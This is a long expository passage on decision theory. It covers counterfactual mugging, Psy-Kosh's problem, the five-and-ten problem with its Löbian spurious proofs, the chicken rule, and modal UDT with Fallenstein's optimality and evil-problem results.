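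But an updating agent can pay here for selfish reasons. If it expects to reason the same way after heads and tails, paying now is evidence that it would have paid on the other outcome, and therefore that Omega will give it $10,000. In the original problem, Omega gives no reward after tails. The new case is a problem for agents that treat their responses to heads and tails as unrelated, but an agent can consistently pay in the new case and refuse in counterfactual mugging.

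### Caring about worlds that are not actual

An agent might also pay because it cares what happens in counterfactual worlds. *Disentangling four motivations* distinguishes this motive from self-modification. An agent with such preferences could update on tails and still pay, because it would value the $10,000 in the heads world despite knowing that world is not actual. But an agent that didn't start with these preferences would have to change its utility function to acquire them.

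An agent with the opposite preference has a reason to refuse. A commenter on *SUDT* (2014), Benja Fallenstein's simple formal version of UDT, describes an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes in worlds it doesn't inhabit. Even if this agent chooses its policy using the prior, it will refuse to pay, because it doesn't care what happens if the coin lands heads. Fallenstein accepts this verdict, since a decision theory shouldn't dictate what an agent values, but doubts that such indifference is just another way of describing updating. In some problems, the agent's choice determines whether it exists as a conscious observer. Its choice then depends partly on the utility it assigns to worlds where it doesn't, and ordinary updating has no equivalent of that utility.

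In a reply to *SUDT*, Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, says he is not totally sure that UDT handles counterfactual mugging correctly, because it is incompatible with ordinary selfishness. If a UDT agent is copied, both copies care equally about the first copy, whereas each copy of a selfish human would care more about itself. Dai suspects that this kind of selfishness produces the intuition that one should refuse to pay. In a later comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), he is still undecided whether a selfish agent should freeze its selfish values as they are when it rewrites itself, rewind them to some earlier state, or keep its "irrational" decision theory. It is therefore unclear whether becoming updateless would serve such an agent's original values at all.

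### Paying as loyalty to a past self

Perhaps the rule "pay Omega" belongs to a separate "commitment theory" about how agents should bind their later selves, rather than to decision theory, which is about which choices are rational. On this reading, an agent resolves as early as possible to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. When Omega asks for $100, the agent pays out of loyalty to the earlier self that made the resolution, and can still agree with the causalist that paying is irrational.

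The recommendations are much the same as those of FDT and UDT, but they no longer depend on claims about changing the past or the reality of other worlds. A general resolution can also cover a game nobody foresaw, whereas someone has to know about Omega's coin to write a contract about it.

A variant of Bomb, a thought experiment by the philosopher William MacAskill, shows how firmly an agent might have to stick to its policy. The agent must take one of two transparent boxes. Taking the right box will spray glitter over the agent's home, which will take hours to clean up. The left box holds a bomb if Omega predicted that the agent would take the right box on seeing a bomb in the left one, and is otherwise empty. Omega is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. A policy of taking the left box even on seeing a bomb almost always saves the agent the cleaning, but carries a one in a trillion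 trillion chance of burning to death. If an agent adopts the policy because it considers this a good trade, and then sees a bomb, following the policy means burning to death.

FDT recommends taking the left box. Many people find it absurd to call this rational, though they can understand someone dying to keep a promise. If they see taking the box as keeping a commitment, they can understand it without accepting that the agent is maximizing its utility.

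It does not settle the original dispute, however. If an agent has made no such resolution before it learns that the coin landed tails, making one that covers this coin would only cost it $100. If the agent did resolve earlier, its later self may have no decision to make. DiGiovanni regards an intention that determines later behaviour as the decision itself. If the later self can still choose, it needs a reason to do what the earlier self resolved to do. Loyalty can be that reason, but if the agent didn't already value loyalty, it has acquired a new value.

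### Psy-Kosh's problem

The LessWrong user Psy-Kosh posed a problem that creates a similar conflict between prior and updated beliefs without a predictor. In the version in *Has anyone solved Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem*, ten people who all want to help the same charity go into separate rooms, and an organizer tosses a fair coin. On heads, the organizer picks one of them at random as a "decider", and on tails, the organizer picks nine. Each person learns only whether they are a decider, and each decider says "yea" or "nay". If all the deciders say "yea", the charity gets $1,000 on tails but $100 on heads. If they all say "nay", it gets $700 either way. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

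Before the toss, a joint plan to say "yea" is worth 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $100 = $550, so the group should agree on "nay" and collect $700. Now one of them learns that she is a decider. This is nine times as likely on tails as on heads, so her probability of tails rises to 90%. If she expects the other deciders to reason as she does, "yea" seems to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910. Every decider can make the same calculation, and if they all act on it, the charity will get $150 less on average.

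Her probability of 90% is correct, so the mistake must come later in her reasoning. One diagnosis is that she takes full credit for a decision she probably shares. On tails, nine people each count the whole $1,000 as the result of their own "yea". If she divides each donation by the number of deciders, "yea" is worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110 and "nay" is worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140, so she says "nay", as originally planned.

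Another diagnosis is that she has left out the half of cases in which she is not a decider. In those cases heads is 90% likely, so a "yea" from the people who reason as she does is worth only 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $190. Averaging this with $910 gives the original $550.

Double counting can also undermine the argument that an agent should pay Omega because it might be a simulation. Suppose Omega asks the real agent for $101 on tails, and on heads runs two simulations of it and pays the real agent $100 if they agree to pay. An agent that gives equal probability to being the real agent or either simulation values paying at (2 × $100 − $101)/3 = $33. But before the toss, the policy of paying is worth −$0.50, because Omega makes only one $100 payment for the two simulations.

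Psy-Kosh's problem becomes counterfactual mugging as the chance of being a decider approaches 100% on tails and zero on heads. Compared with "yea", saying "nay" costs the charity $300 on tails and gains it $600 on heads. Before the toss, "nay" is better by (−$300 + $600)/2 = $150. Once someone learns that she is a decider, "nay" looks worse by 0.9 × $300 − 0.1 × $600 = $210 if she doesn't correct for shared credit. As her probability of tails rises from 90% towards 100%, this apparent loss approaches $300, while the advantage before the toss remains $150. In the limit, a decider knows that the coin landed tails, and "nay" means giving up $300 for the sake of a heads outcome that she knows did not happen. The donation on heads can then depend on the policy only if someone predicts what the deciders would have said.

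Fallenstein calls a more extreme version the "probably counterfactual mugging". Omega tosses a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of heads. If it lands heads, Omega asks each of a million people to guess the result. If it lands tails, Omega asks only one of them, chosen at random. Omega saves humanity if everyone it asks guesses correctly, and destroys humanity otherwise. Anyone who is asked should believe by about 1,000 to 1 that the coin landed heads. Yet humanity is saved with probability 99.9% if everyone's policy is to guess tails, and only 0.1% if it is to guess heads.

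These cases are good evidence against combining an updated probability with full credit for a shared decision. They are weaker evidence for UDT, because an agent that updates and divides the credit can also get them right. Suppose Psy-Kosh's group has N members, with one decider on heads and N − 1 on tails. If the deciders divide the credit, "nay" beats "yea" by $300/N, however large the group and however certain a decider becomes that the coin landed tails. If heads instead produces no deciders, and a predictor works out what they would have said, each of the N − 1 deciders on tails is certain of tails. The $600 advantage of "nay" on heads then drops out of the calculation, and "yea" wins by $300/(N − 1). A UDT agent says "nay" in both versions because the possible donations and the odds of the coin are the same. An updating agent that divides the credit switches to "yea" because it could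 no longer have been a decider on heads.

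## The five-and-ten problem: proving that the better option is worse

Under UDT, an agent pays Omega because the policy of paying is worth more than the policy of refusing. That comparison relies on a logical counterfactual. Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* replaces the counterfactual with a search for proofs. The agent is a program A, and the world is a program U that calls A and returns a utility. A has the source code of both. Once A has proved in PA what utility each action yields, it picks the action with the highest proven utility, as other proof-based agents do.

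The five-and-ten problem gives this agent, which cares only about money, an easy choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. U's code returns 5 for one action and 10 for the other, so there are short, sensible proofs of what each action yields. Yet the agent may take the $5 because it has correctly proved that if it takes the $10, it will get nothing.

### The derivation

Benson-Tilsen (2014) explains how this happens in *UDT with Known Search Order*. Below, "A = 5" means the agent takes the $5, "U = 5" means it gets a utility of 5, and □ means "PA proves". PA proves every line in the middle column. Asterisks mark the two steps that depend on what the agent knows about its own search.

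| Line | What PA proves | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A = 5 → U = 5 | U's code pays 5 for this action. |
| 2 | □(A = 5 → U = 5) | PA can check the proof of line 1. |
| 3* | The agent finds the proof of A = 5 → U = 5. | The agent knows its search will reach this proof before any rival. |
| 4 | □(A = 5) → □(A ≠ 10) | The agent takes only one bill. |
| 5 | □(A = 5) → □(A = 10 → U = 0) | If A = 10 is provably false, it provably implies anything. |
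| 6* | □(A = 5) → the agent finds the proof of A = 10 → U = 0. | The agent knows its search will reach this proof before any rival. |
| 7 | □(A = 5) → A = 5 | Comparing 5 with 0, the agent takes the $5. |
| 8 | A = 5 | Löb's theorem, applied to line 7. |

Everything PA proves here is true, so A takes the $5. "If A takes the $10, it gets 0" is also true, but only because A doesn't take the $10. This is a spurious counterfactual, and proving it helps lead A to take the $5, which makes the statement true.

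Lines 3 and 6 go from "a proof exists" to "the agent will find it". For line 6, the agent has to know that if PA proves the $10 action yields 0, its search will find that proof before any proof that the action yields something else, including 10. Not every agent knows this about itself, because if every agent did, the same argument with the bills swapped would prove A = 10, and PA would be inconsistent.

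More thinking can cause the mistake instead of correcting it. Demski and Garrabrant describe a simplified agent that takes the $10 by default, and takes the $5 only if it finds a proof that assigns the $5 a higher utility. With a short search it takes the $10. With a long enough search it always takes the $5, because it finds the spurious proof.

People don't seem to have this trouble. A woman who knows she will take the $10 may have absurd ideas about what would have to be true for her to take the $5, such as that she had gone blind. These ideas do no harm, because she rejects the $5 anyway. The agent's absurd belief is about the better option, and the agent never discovers that the belief is false because it never takes that option.

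### How the first guess decides the action

Benson-Tilsen works out which action an agent will take if the agent knows its own search order. The agent can consult an oracle that says whether PA proves a given statement. No real program could have such an oracle, but it simplifies the analysis because the agent finds any proof that exists. For each action, the agent goes down a list of possible utilities, asking whether PA proves that the action leads to each one, and records the first utility for which the answer is yes. Then it takes the action with the highest recorded utility. The world is transparent, meaning that PA proves the true utility of every action.

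For each action, the agent can record only the true utility or the first utility on its list. Suppose the oracle answered yes for a false utility. PA then proves that taking the action implies that utility, and it also proves that taking the action implies the true one. An action can't have two utilities, so PA proves that the agent doesn't take the action. PA therefore proves every implication about taking that action, and the oracle would have answered yes to the first question. The agent's choice therefore depends only on the true utilities and the first utilities listed.

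Call the true utility of action i uᵢ and the first guess fᵢ. If two utilities are equal, the one belonging to the action with the higher number counts as greater. Action k **dominates** action i if both uₖ and fₖ are greater than fᵢ. An action is **safe** if

- it dominates every action with a greater true utility, and
- no action with a lower true utility dominates it.

Benson-Tilsen proves that there is always exactly one safe action, and that the agent takes it.

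Suppose the first guess is 5 for the $5 action and 0 for the $10 action. The true utility of the $5 action is also 5, so its true utility and first guess both exceed the first guess for the $10 action. The $5 action therefore dominates the $10 action. The agent takes the $5 because that action is safe, as there is no worse action, while the $10 action is unsafe because a worse action dominates it.

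Suppose both first guesses are infinite, where infinity is a symbol that counts as greater than any number. The $5 action no longer dominates the $10 action, because 5 is not greater than infinity. Only the $10 action is safe, and the agent takes it. Löb's theorem can't produce the earlier result here. If PA proved that the agent would not take the $10, the agent would record infinity for the $10, which would give it no reason to reject it.

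Ties aside, an agent choosing between these two bills wrongly takes the $5 exactly when its first guess for the $10 is less than 5 and less than its first guess for the $5. The true value of the better option doesn't affect this. An agent whose first guesses were 5 for the $5 bill and 0 for the other would still take the $5 if the other bill were worth a million dollars.

Infinite first guesses have much the same effect as the chicken rule, by which an agent immediately takes any action it proves it won't take. Benson-Tilsen shows that only guesses at least as high as every possible outcome guarantee the best action. These safeguards protect an agent reasoning about itself, but not one evaluating another program. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns Low, in a world that pays 3 for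 High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. A procedure that looks for proofs of the best outcome first might check Med before High. PA proves that the program doesn't return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3. The procedure then reports that Med would have been the program's best choice.

### Finding a spurious proof by accident

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) produces the same $5 loss without an oracle. Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT. In his example, a separate program gives the agent a proof that some action is best. The agent checks the proof and, if it is valid, takes that action. The agent receives 5 for action 1 and 10 for any other action.

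The program supplying the proof searches for a proof of the statement X, "action 1 yields 5, and any other action yields at most 5". If X is provable, the program will find a proof and give it to the agent, the agent will take action 1, and X will be true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove X. The agent therefore receives a valid proof, takes action 1, and gets 5. Checking that a proof is valid doesn't by itself protect an agent from whoever chooses which proofs it sees.

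The supplier in this example is malicious, but Slepnev points out that a careless designer could build something similar. Suppose the world runs a long computation before paying out the 10. The sensible proof that taking the 10 is better has to account for that computation, while the spurious proof does not and stays about as short as before. An agent that begins with the actions likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious proof first. If the computation ended by paying 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the right action, and an observer would not notice the flaw.

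Demski and Garrabrant's simplified agent searches through all combinations of 0, 5 and 10. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* is therefore not quite fair when it objects that the agent is hard-coded to look for one arbitrary statement instead of the best action. But Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making $10 the default, so that a proof could only push the agent towards the $5. If the agent instead searches short proofs first and acts on the first ones it finds, it takes the $10. The problem returns when the world becomes harder to predict, for the reason Slepnev gives.

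One suggestion for distinguishing spurious implications from genuine ones is to distrust "if P, then Q" when its shortest proof works by refuting P. Slepnev says, in a reply to a commenter on his earlier post *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), that he can defeat any such criterion by adjusting the formal system so that some proofs are longer than others.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a more surprising failure of proof length. Action 2 yields 5, while action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that doing so yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Since PA is presumably consistent, action 1 would intuitively yield 10. But PA proves that taking action 1 yields 0, by the following argument. If the agent takes action 1, then PA proves both that action 1 yields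 10 and that the agent takes it. PA therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent and action 1 yields 0. This proof is fairly short, and PA has no proof that action 1 yields 10, so preferring the shorter proof would select the wrong answer.

### Conditioning on the action

An agent could condition on taking the $10, as EDT does, instead of looking for implications. But if it is certain that it will take the $5, it runs into EDT's 0/0 problem.

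Demski and Garrabrant doubt that keeping the agent slightly uncertain about itself is enough to prevent this failure. An agent that is 95% confident it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the whole spurious argument on the assumption that it does.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes a similar failure that doesn't involve proofs. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a kind of market, in which simple programs bet on which statements will turn out to be true. Suppose one very rich trader bets that the agent will do badly if it takes the $10, and the bet is void if the agent takes the $5. The bet lowers the market's estimate of how well taking the $10 would go, so the agent takes the $5. The trader then gets its money back and repeats the bet the next day. The market never corrects the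 estimate, because nobody observes what would have happened if the agent had taken the $10.

A commenter on Garrabrant's post qualifies this objection to conditioning, noting that a modified inductor would handle this particular case if it gave probability 1 to anything already proven and respected simple logical relations between statements. But the modification helps only when the agent can prove what its actions lead to, and much of the point of using probabilities is to handle cases where it can't. The rich trader is also a worst case. The commenter expects such cases to correspond to real problems in very capable agents, but calls the question difficult.

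A more reliable remedy is exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes each action at unpredictable moments and learns from the results. Garrabrant's agent then learns to take the $10 nearly all the time. But it also has to try disastrous actions, and the results of doing something at random may differ from the results of doing it regularly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. If the agent steals once at random, it might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen the theft. If it concludes that stealing is worthwhile, it will steal predictably, and the interviewer won't hire it.

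In the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), the commenter Gurkenglas suggests giving the agent an infinitely small chance of exploring, which would keep the conditional probabilities defined without making the agent worse off. Garrabrant replies with a version of the problem in which an agent and its exact copy each choose a bill, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Let p be the agent's probability of taking the $10. If the agent reasons that its twin will do the same as it does, its utility is 5 + 5p, so taking the $10 is better. But by Löb's theorem it may also prove that the twin takes the $5, which makes its utility 5 − 5p, so taking the $5 is better. Garrabrant supposes that an agent with two conflicting formulas falls back on the $5, which completes the Löbian loop. Gurkenglas answers that the twin has the same tiny chance of exploring, so the agent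 can't prove what the twin will do. Garrabrant's underlying objection is that the proposal protects the agent's beliefs about its own action by implicitly separating the agent from its environment, and a copy of the agent can be part of the environment.

### Substituting another program

A simple way for the agent to get the right answer in the original problem is to ask what U would pay if it ran a program that just returns 10 in place of A, rather than what follows if A returns 10. The answer is 10, and nothing the agent can prove about itself changes that, because the question is no longer about A. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this method evaluates every policy correctly if the payoff depends only on the action. He keeps the troublesome implications anyway, because he wants to understand agents that can use logic to recognise copies of themselves.

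Slepnev's 2011 post contains a version of Newcomb's problem in which this makes a difference. U calls A twice, once to determine whether the second box contains $1,000,000 and once to determine which boxes the agent takes. PA proves from U's code alone that if A one-boxes, U returns 1,000,000, and if A two-boxes, U returns 1,000. An agent that compares these implications takes one box.

If the agent substitutes another program only in the second call, the contents of the box don't change, two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead, and the agent is reasoning like a CDT agent. Substituting in both calls gives the right answer, but this requires telling the agent that the call that fills the box is also a call to itself. Slepnev says in the comments that his agent isn't given a list of its copies and has to find them itself. Even if someone scrambles U's code, the agent can succeed as long as PA proves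 that the scrambled program is equivalent to the original. Another commenter says that anyone who could already find every instance of A would have solved the problem.

Soares and Fallenstein show how a proof search does this in their prisoner's dilemma between exact copies. Their agent considers outcomes from best to worst. It finds no proof that either action yields 3, the payoff for defecting while the opponent cooperates, because that would require the two programs to act differently. It then proves that cooperating yields 2, and cooperates. Nobody has to tell the agent that its opponent is a copy. An agent that evaluated its options by replacing only its own program with "always cooperate" or "always defect" would hold the opponent's move fixed and defect.

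Demski and Garrabrant suspect that substitution seems so natural because whoever writes down a decision problem has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, leaving a place where different programs can go. They consider making this separation most of the work, and an agent inside the world has to do it for itself.

### Drawing the dependencies

The main alternative to proofs is a graph that includes arrows for logical dependence, as in FDT and its forerunner, Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. To evaluate the $10, the agent sets the node for its own computation to "take the $10" and follows the arrows to a payoff of 10. Even if the agent can prove that it won't take the $10, the calculated payoff is still 10, because the agent replaces the node's value instead of reasoning from it.

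All this assumes that the agent has the graph. Soares and Fallenstein ask how it would recognise its own algorithm in an opponent whose code is in an unfamiliar programming language or deliberately obscured. Even a perfect detector of exact copies wouldn't be enough, because an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma might do what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the same payoffs as before, cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. To calculate these values, the agent needs a graph in which the opponent's move depends partly on the agent's algorithm and partly on chance.

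It is even less clear where the graph's arrows should go when the opponent never refers to the agent's code and acts on a rough model of how such agents behave. Changing the agent's output should change what a good model predicts, but nobody has defined how changing one mathematical fact affects the others. Soares and Fallenstein observe that such a definition would make the graph unnecessary, because the world is itself an algorithm that contains the agent, and the agent could apply the definition to it directly. This led them to proof search, which needs no graph but allows spurious counterfactuals.

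### Doing without the comparison

*The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) traces the failure to the comparison between actions. A satisficer that wants at least $7 needs only a proof that the action it takes yields $7 or more. It can't prove this of the $5, because it would then take the $5 and get only $5, and PA would have proved something false.

But someone has to choose the threshold, and an agent that accepts anything above $7 has no reason to look for $20. A more ambitious agent might have a fallback action and depart from it only if it proves that another action is better. Fallenstein calls this a "meliorizer", and it is a plausible design for realistic agents, which can seldom prove that any action is the best available. But a meliorizer has to compare actions again, which brings back the original problem. If the fallback is to take the $10, the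 agent may prove that doing so yields 1 and take the $5 instead. Its proof is then vacuously true, because it never takes the $10.

In the *Decision Theory* comments, the user Shmi proposes dropping the question. An agent could inspect its algorithm, see that it takes the $10, and stop there, since anything that took the $5 would be a different agent. Nesov replies that inspecting the algorithm is pointless unless the result can affect the decision. If it can, the algorithm needs a response to every result it might get, including ones that turn out to be impossible.

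Shmi's proposal also leaves out the reason the algorithm takes the $10, and in games with other players that reason is often an event that never happens. Suppose parents pay a kidnapper's ransom because of what they believe he would do if they refused, and he took the child because of what he believed they would do when threatened. If all of them are deterministic programs, the refusal is as impossible as A taking the $10. Game theorists call such events "off the path of play", and what players expect to happen off the path helps determine which path they take. If the parents reached a spurious conclusion about refusing, they might pay a kidnapper who would have let the child go.

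## The chicken rule: an agent that refuses to know its own choice

In 2011, Vladimir Nesov proposed a way to stop a proof-based agent from acting on spurious counterfactuals. If the agent proves that it won't take some action, it takes that action at once. Writers on LessWrong call this "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Taking the action makes the proved statement false, so if the agent's theory proves only true statements, the agent will never find such a proof.

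*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* builds the rule into an agent with an oracle for PA. The agent follows three steps:

1. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a utility that PA proves it leads to. If some action has no such utility, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest utility found.

### Why the rule never fires

Suppose the agent finds a PA proof at step 1 that it doesn't take the $10. It then takes the $10, so PA has proved something false. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true, and mathematicians generally accept that PA is sound. If they are right, no such proof exists and the agent never acts on the rule.

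The rule still prevents spurious proofs. If PA proved both a true and a false value for taking the $10, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. The rule guarantees that a sound theory never proves this. PA therefore proves only the true value of each action, so the agent compares 5 with 10 and takes the $10.

The Löbian derivation of the $5 choice needed the premise that if PA proves the agent takes the $5, then the agent takes it. PA can no longer prove that premise, because a proof that the agent takes the $5 yields a proof that it doesn't take the $10, and an agent that checks the $10 first would respond by taking the $10.

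Vladimir Slepnev, who wrote the post, first said that the rule could fire only if PA were inconsistent. A reader pointed out that PA might merely be unsound. Which of these applies depends on the order in which the agent checks its actions. If PA proves that the agent won't take the first action checked, it also proves that this proof exists and that the agent will therefore take the action, so PA is inconsistent. A proof in the comments shows that if the rule fires on the second action, PA might still be consistent, but it would prove its own inconsistency.

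A program without an oracle can get the same protection if its designer knows that the sensible proofs of what each action yields have at most L symbols. Combining a sensible proof with a spurious one that is also within this limit proves, in slightly more than 2L symbols, that the program won't take the action. The program can therefore search for such refutations up to that length before it compares actions. But this depends on knowing L, and Slepnev criticises an earlier proof-based design for relying on a length limit that nobody could derive from the world's code alone.

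### The only way to win

The agent in Benson-Tilsen's paper has no separate chicken step, but it gets the same protection by first guessing that each action yields infinite utility. He proves as a corollary that if a designer knows only which actions and utilities are possible, only first guesses of infinity, or of the highest possible utility if there is one, guarantee that the agent takes the best action.

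The proof constructs a world in which any other strategy fails. Suppose some first guess is too low. Let i be the action with the lowest first guess, and let y be a possible utility above that guess. The designer can't exclude a world in which another action, k, yields y. The true utility of k and its first guess then both exceed the first guess for i, so k dominates i. Now let i yield more than y. Action i is better than k, but the agent never takes an action that a worse action dominates, so it will pass up i however much i is worth.

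For example, an agent whose first guesses are $100 for one action and $200 for another chooses correctly between payoffs of $5 and $10. But if the first action yields $1,000 and the second yields $150, the agent takes the $150. Its designer would have seen only correct choices until the payoffs rose above $100.

The proof assumes that some possible payoff is greater than y, which can fail when there are few possible payoffs. If the only possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10, first guesses of 10 for action 1 and 5 for action 2 also guarantee the best choice, because Benson-Tilsen's agent breaks ties in favour of the higher-numbered action. The corollary has no such exceptions if there is no highest possible payoff.

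The corollary applies to a narrow class of agents, which have an oracle, know the order in which they consider utilities, and make a single choice in a deterministic world whose code they have. That world must be transparent to PA and "behavioral", meaning that its payoff depends on the action alone. The corollary's "only" covers ways of ordering this agent's search, not other designs, such as agents that substitute other programs for themselves. Benson-Tilsen calls the result "some small evidence" that agents that know every consequence of their beliefs may have to limit their self-knowledge.

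### Asking about the best outcome first

Slepnev later restated proof-based UDT in provability logic, which treats □ as a logical symbol with its own rules. In this setting, a computer without an oracle can work out what an agent does. The resulting agent, modal UDT, starts with the best outcome and checks each action in turn to see whether PA proves that the action leads to that outcome. It takes the first action with such a proof. If there is none, it moves on to the second-best outcome, and so on. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it takes a default action.

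Modal UDT gets the effect of the chicken rule from this order. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take some action, it would also prove that the action leads to the best outcome, since a false antecedent implies anything. The agent would therefore stop while still considering the best outcome. It would either take the supposedly impossible action, which can't happen if PA is sound, or have already taken another action that does lead to the best outcome, so a spurious proof can't lead it to a worse one.

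In the five-and-ten problem, modal UDT can even know its own choice. If it considers the $10 action before the $5 action, PA proves that taking the $10 yields $10, so the agent takes it. PA can formalize this reasoning and prove that the agent takes the $10. PA then also proves absurd claims about taking the $5, but the agent has already stopped searching. If the agent considers the $5 action first, it takes the $5 only if PA proves that it doesn't, so PA can't prove what it will do.

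Benja Fallenstein proved that modal UDT is optimal in a limited sense. The theorem covers problems that are provably extensional, which means PA can prove that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. For every such problem, some true statement φ can be added to PA so that modal UDT, searching for proofs in the stronger theory, gets the best outcome any agent could get.

The outcome depends only on the action, so let φ be the table of what each action leads to. The stronger theory then proves that the best action leads to the best achievable outcome, so the search stops there at the latest. It could stop too early only if the agent found a proof that some action leads to an even better outcome. The agent would then take that action and, since the stronger theory is sound, get that outcome, which contradicts the assumption that no agent can achieve it.

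For any problem the theorem covers, it is enough to add to PA the statements that PA is consistent, that PA with this addition is consistent, and so on for enough steps, so φ doesn't need to contain a different table of answers for every problem. A related theorem shows that modal UDT does at least as well as a rival decision theory on a provably extensional problem if modal UDT's proof system can prove what the rival does and what outcome the rival gets.

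### Evil problems

Fallenstein's theorem guarantees a strong enough theory for each problem, but no single theory could work for every problem. The LessWrong user drnickbone described a way to defeat any given decision theory, and Fallenstein then formalized it. Suppose a world contains a $10 prize behind each of two doors, left and right. The world calculates which door a particular decision theory, T, would choose in this same situation. Anyone who chooses that door gets only $5, while anyone who chooses the other gets $10.

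The problem is extensional because the payoff depends only on which door the agent chooses. Yet T always gets $5, while a trivial program that always chooses the other door gets $10. This holds for modal UDT searching for proofs in PA. A version that searches in a strong enough theory can prove what the PA version does and choose the other door, but the stronger version has an evil problem of its own.

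Evil problems are less damaging if we ask whether T itself could have done better. If T had chosen the other door, the world's calculation would have given that door too, and T would still have got $5. A different program would do better than T, which matters to an engineer. But an agent evaluating its own options with logical counterfactuals compares its possible choices, and no other choice by T would improve the result.

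Modal UDT can also lose outside the class covered by the theorem. If the outcome in a world depends on whether PA proves something about the agent's action, two agents that take the same action may get different outcomes. The chicken rule can itself cause the failure in such worlds, as in Troll Bridge.

### Would the agent delete the rule?

Benson-Tilsen leaves open whether a UDT agent would delete the chicken rule from its source code if it could. The simple case for deletion is that the rule never fires if PA is sound, and checking for refutations takes time. If the designer had mistakenly given the agent an unsound theory, the rule might even make it do something terrible.

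*Musings on Exploration* treats the chicken rule in proof-based agents as an implicit form of exploration, and predicts that agents will probably remove exploration steps as they develop. Its examples of actions that nobody should explore include launching a nuclear arsenal and flying downwards when already near the ground. These examples are good reasons to remove random exploration, which does make an agent do such things, but weaker reasons to remove the chicken rule, which is never triggered if the agent's theory is sound.

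A commenter on the post objects that a proof-based agent may be unable to make sensible decisions without the chicken rule, and that it could recognise this when considering whether to delete the rule. The commenter compares the choice to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where what an agent would do on seeing a full or empty box affects what the predictor puts in it. Similarly, what a proof-based agent would do on finding a proof about its own action affects which proofs exist. The rule can therefore be useful even though the agent never finds such a proof.

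Another commenter, on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, suggests dropping step 1 and ignoring any action that PA proves the agent won't take. Nesov replies that this might leave the agent with only one action to consider. If PA proved that it takes the $5, it would take the $5, whatever the $10 was worth. He calls this fatalist decision-making, because the agent asks what it will do according to the laws of nature when it should ask what to do. The chicken rule keeps every action available for comparison.

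An agent that reasons in PA can't prove that the rule never fires. To prove this for the $10, PA would have to prove that it doesn't prove "the agent doesn't take the $10". An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so PA would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem forbids. The claim that the rule never fires relies on a stronger assumption, that PA is sound.

No published theorem appears to settle whether the agent would keep the rule. *Working through a small tiling result* studies proof-based programs that decide which successors to accept. A modified version of one program accepts the original as a successor, but still rejects a successor that needs only a proof that a suitable proof exists. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an informal research note, cites a theorem that one version of UDT never strictly prefers modifying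 itself to its best alternative. That setting uses probabilities, and an agent with no strict preference might be indifferent between keeping the rule and deleting it.

The following argument is an analysis based on the definitions above, not a published result. Suppose an agent can keep or delete the rule before it faces the five-and-ten problem. If it deletes the rule, its successor will know its own search order and have first guesses that lead to the $5. PA can prove this through the Löbian derivation, so deletion has a proven value of $5.

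If the agent keeps the rule, its successor will take the $10, but PA can't prove that outright. A proof that the successor takes the $10 would yield a proof that it doesn't take the $5. The rule would then make it take the $5, so PA would have proved something false. The original agent only needs to prove the conditional "if I keep the rule, I get $10", but whether it can may depend on details such as the order in which it and its successor check their actions. Slepnev's agent gives up without choosing if it finds no value for keeping the rule. An agent that changes its code only after proving that the change is an improvement would keep the rule.

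Suppose the agent deciding about the successor reasons in a stronger theory that proves PA is sound. It can prove that a successor with the rule takes the $10, while one without it takes the $5. It can also prove that the rule never fires in the successor, but it would still include the rule, because the rule changes what PA can prove about the successor. But the stronger agent also needs a chicken rule for proofs in its own theory, and it can't prove that its own rule never fires.

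An agent therefore has a strong reason to keep the rule when it designs another agent that uses a weaker theory. When an agent judges its own rule, neither the rule's never firing nor its usefulness in the five-and-ten problem is enough to show whether the agent would keep it. An agent such as modal UDT, which gets the same protection from the order of its search, has no separate clause to delete, but it would face a similar question if someone offered to change that order.

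### What the rule costs

An agent that uses the explicit rule can't prove what it will do before it does it. Benson-Tilsen describes this as deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge. This matters for planning because the best action now often depends on what the agent will do later. In the analysis of deletion, the agent struggled to value the rule because, under the rule, it couldn't tell what its successor would choose.

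The rule also gives counterfactuals an odd meaning. The agent can consider taking the $5 because PA doesn't refute that action, so some model of PA (a structure in which all the axioms hold) contains an agent that takes it. Some models contain extra "numbers" beyond the ordinary ones, and these can encode "proofs" that nobody could write down. In a model where the agent takes the $5, the chicken rule fires because the model contains such a "proof" that the agent won't take it. The agent therefore evaluates the $5 by looking at worlds where its own theory "proves" something false. This does no harm if the payoff depends only on which bill the agent takes, but the payoff can also depend on whether such a false "proof" exists.

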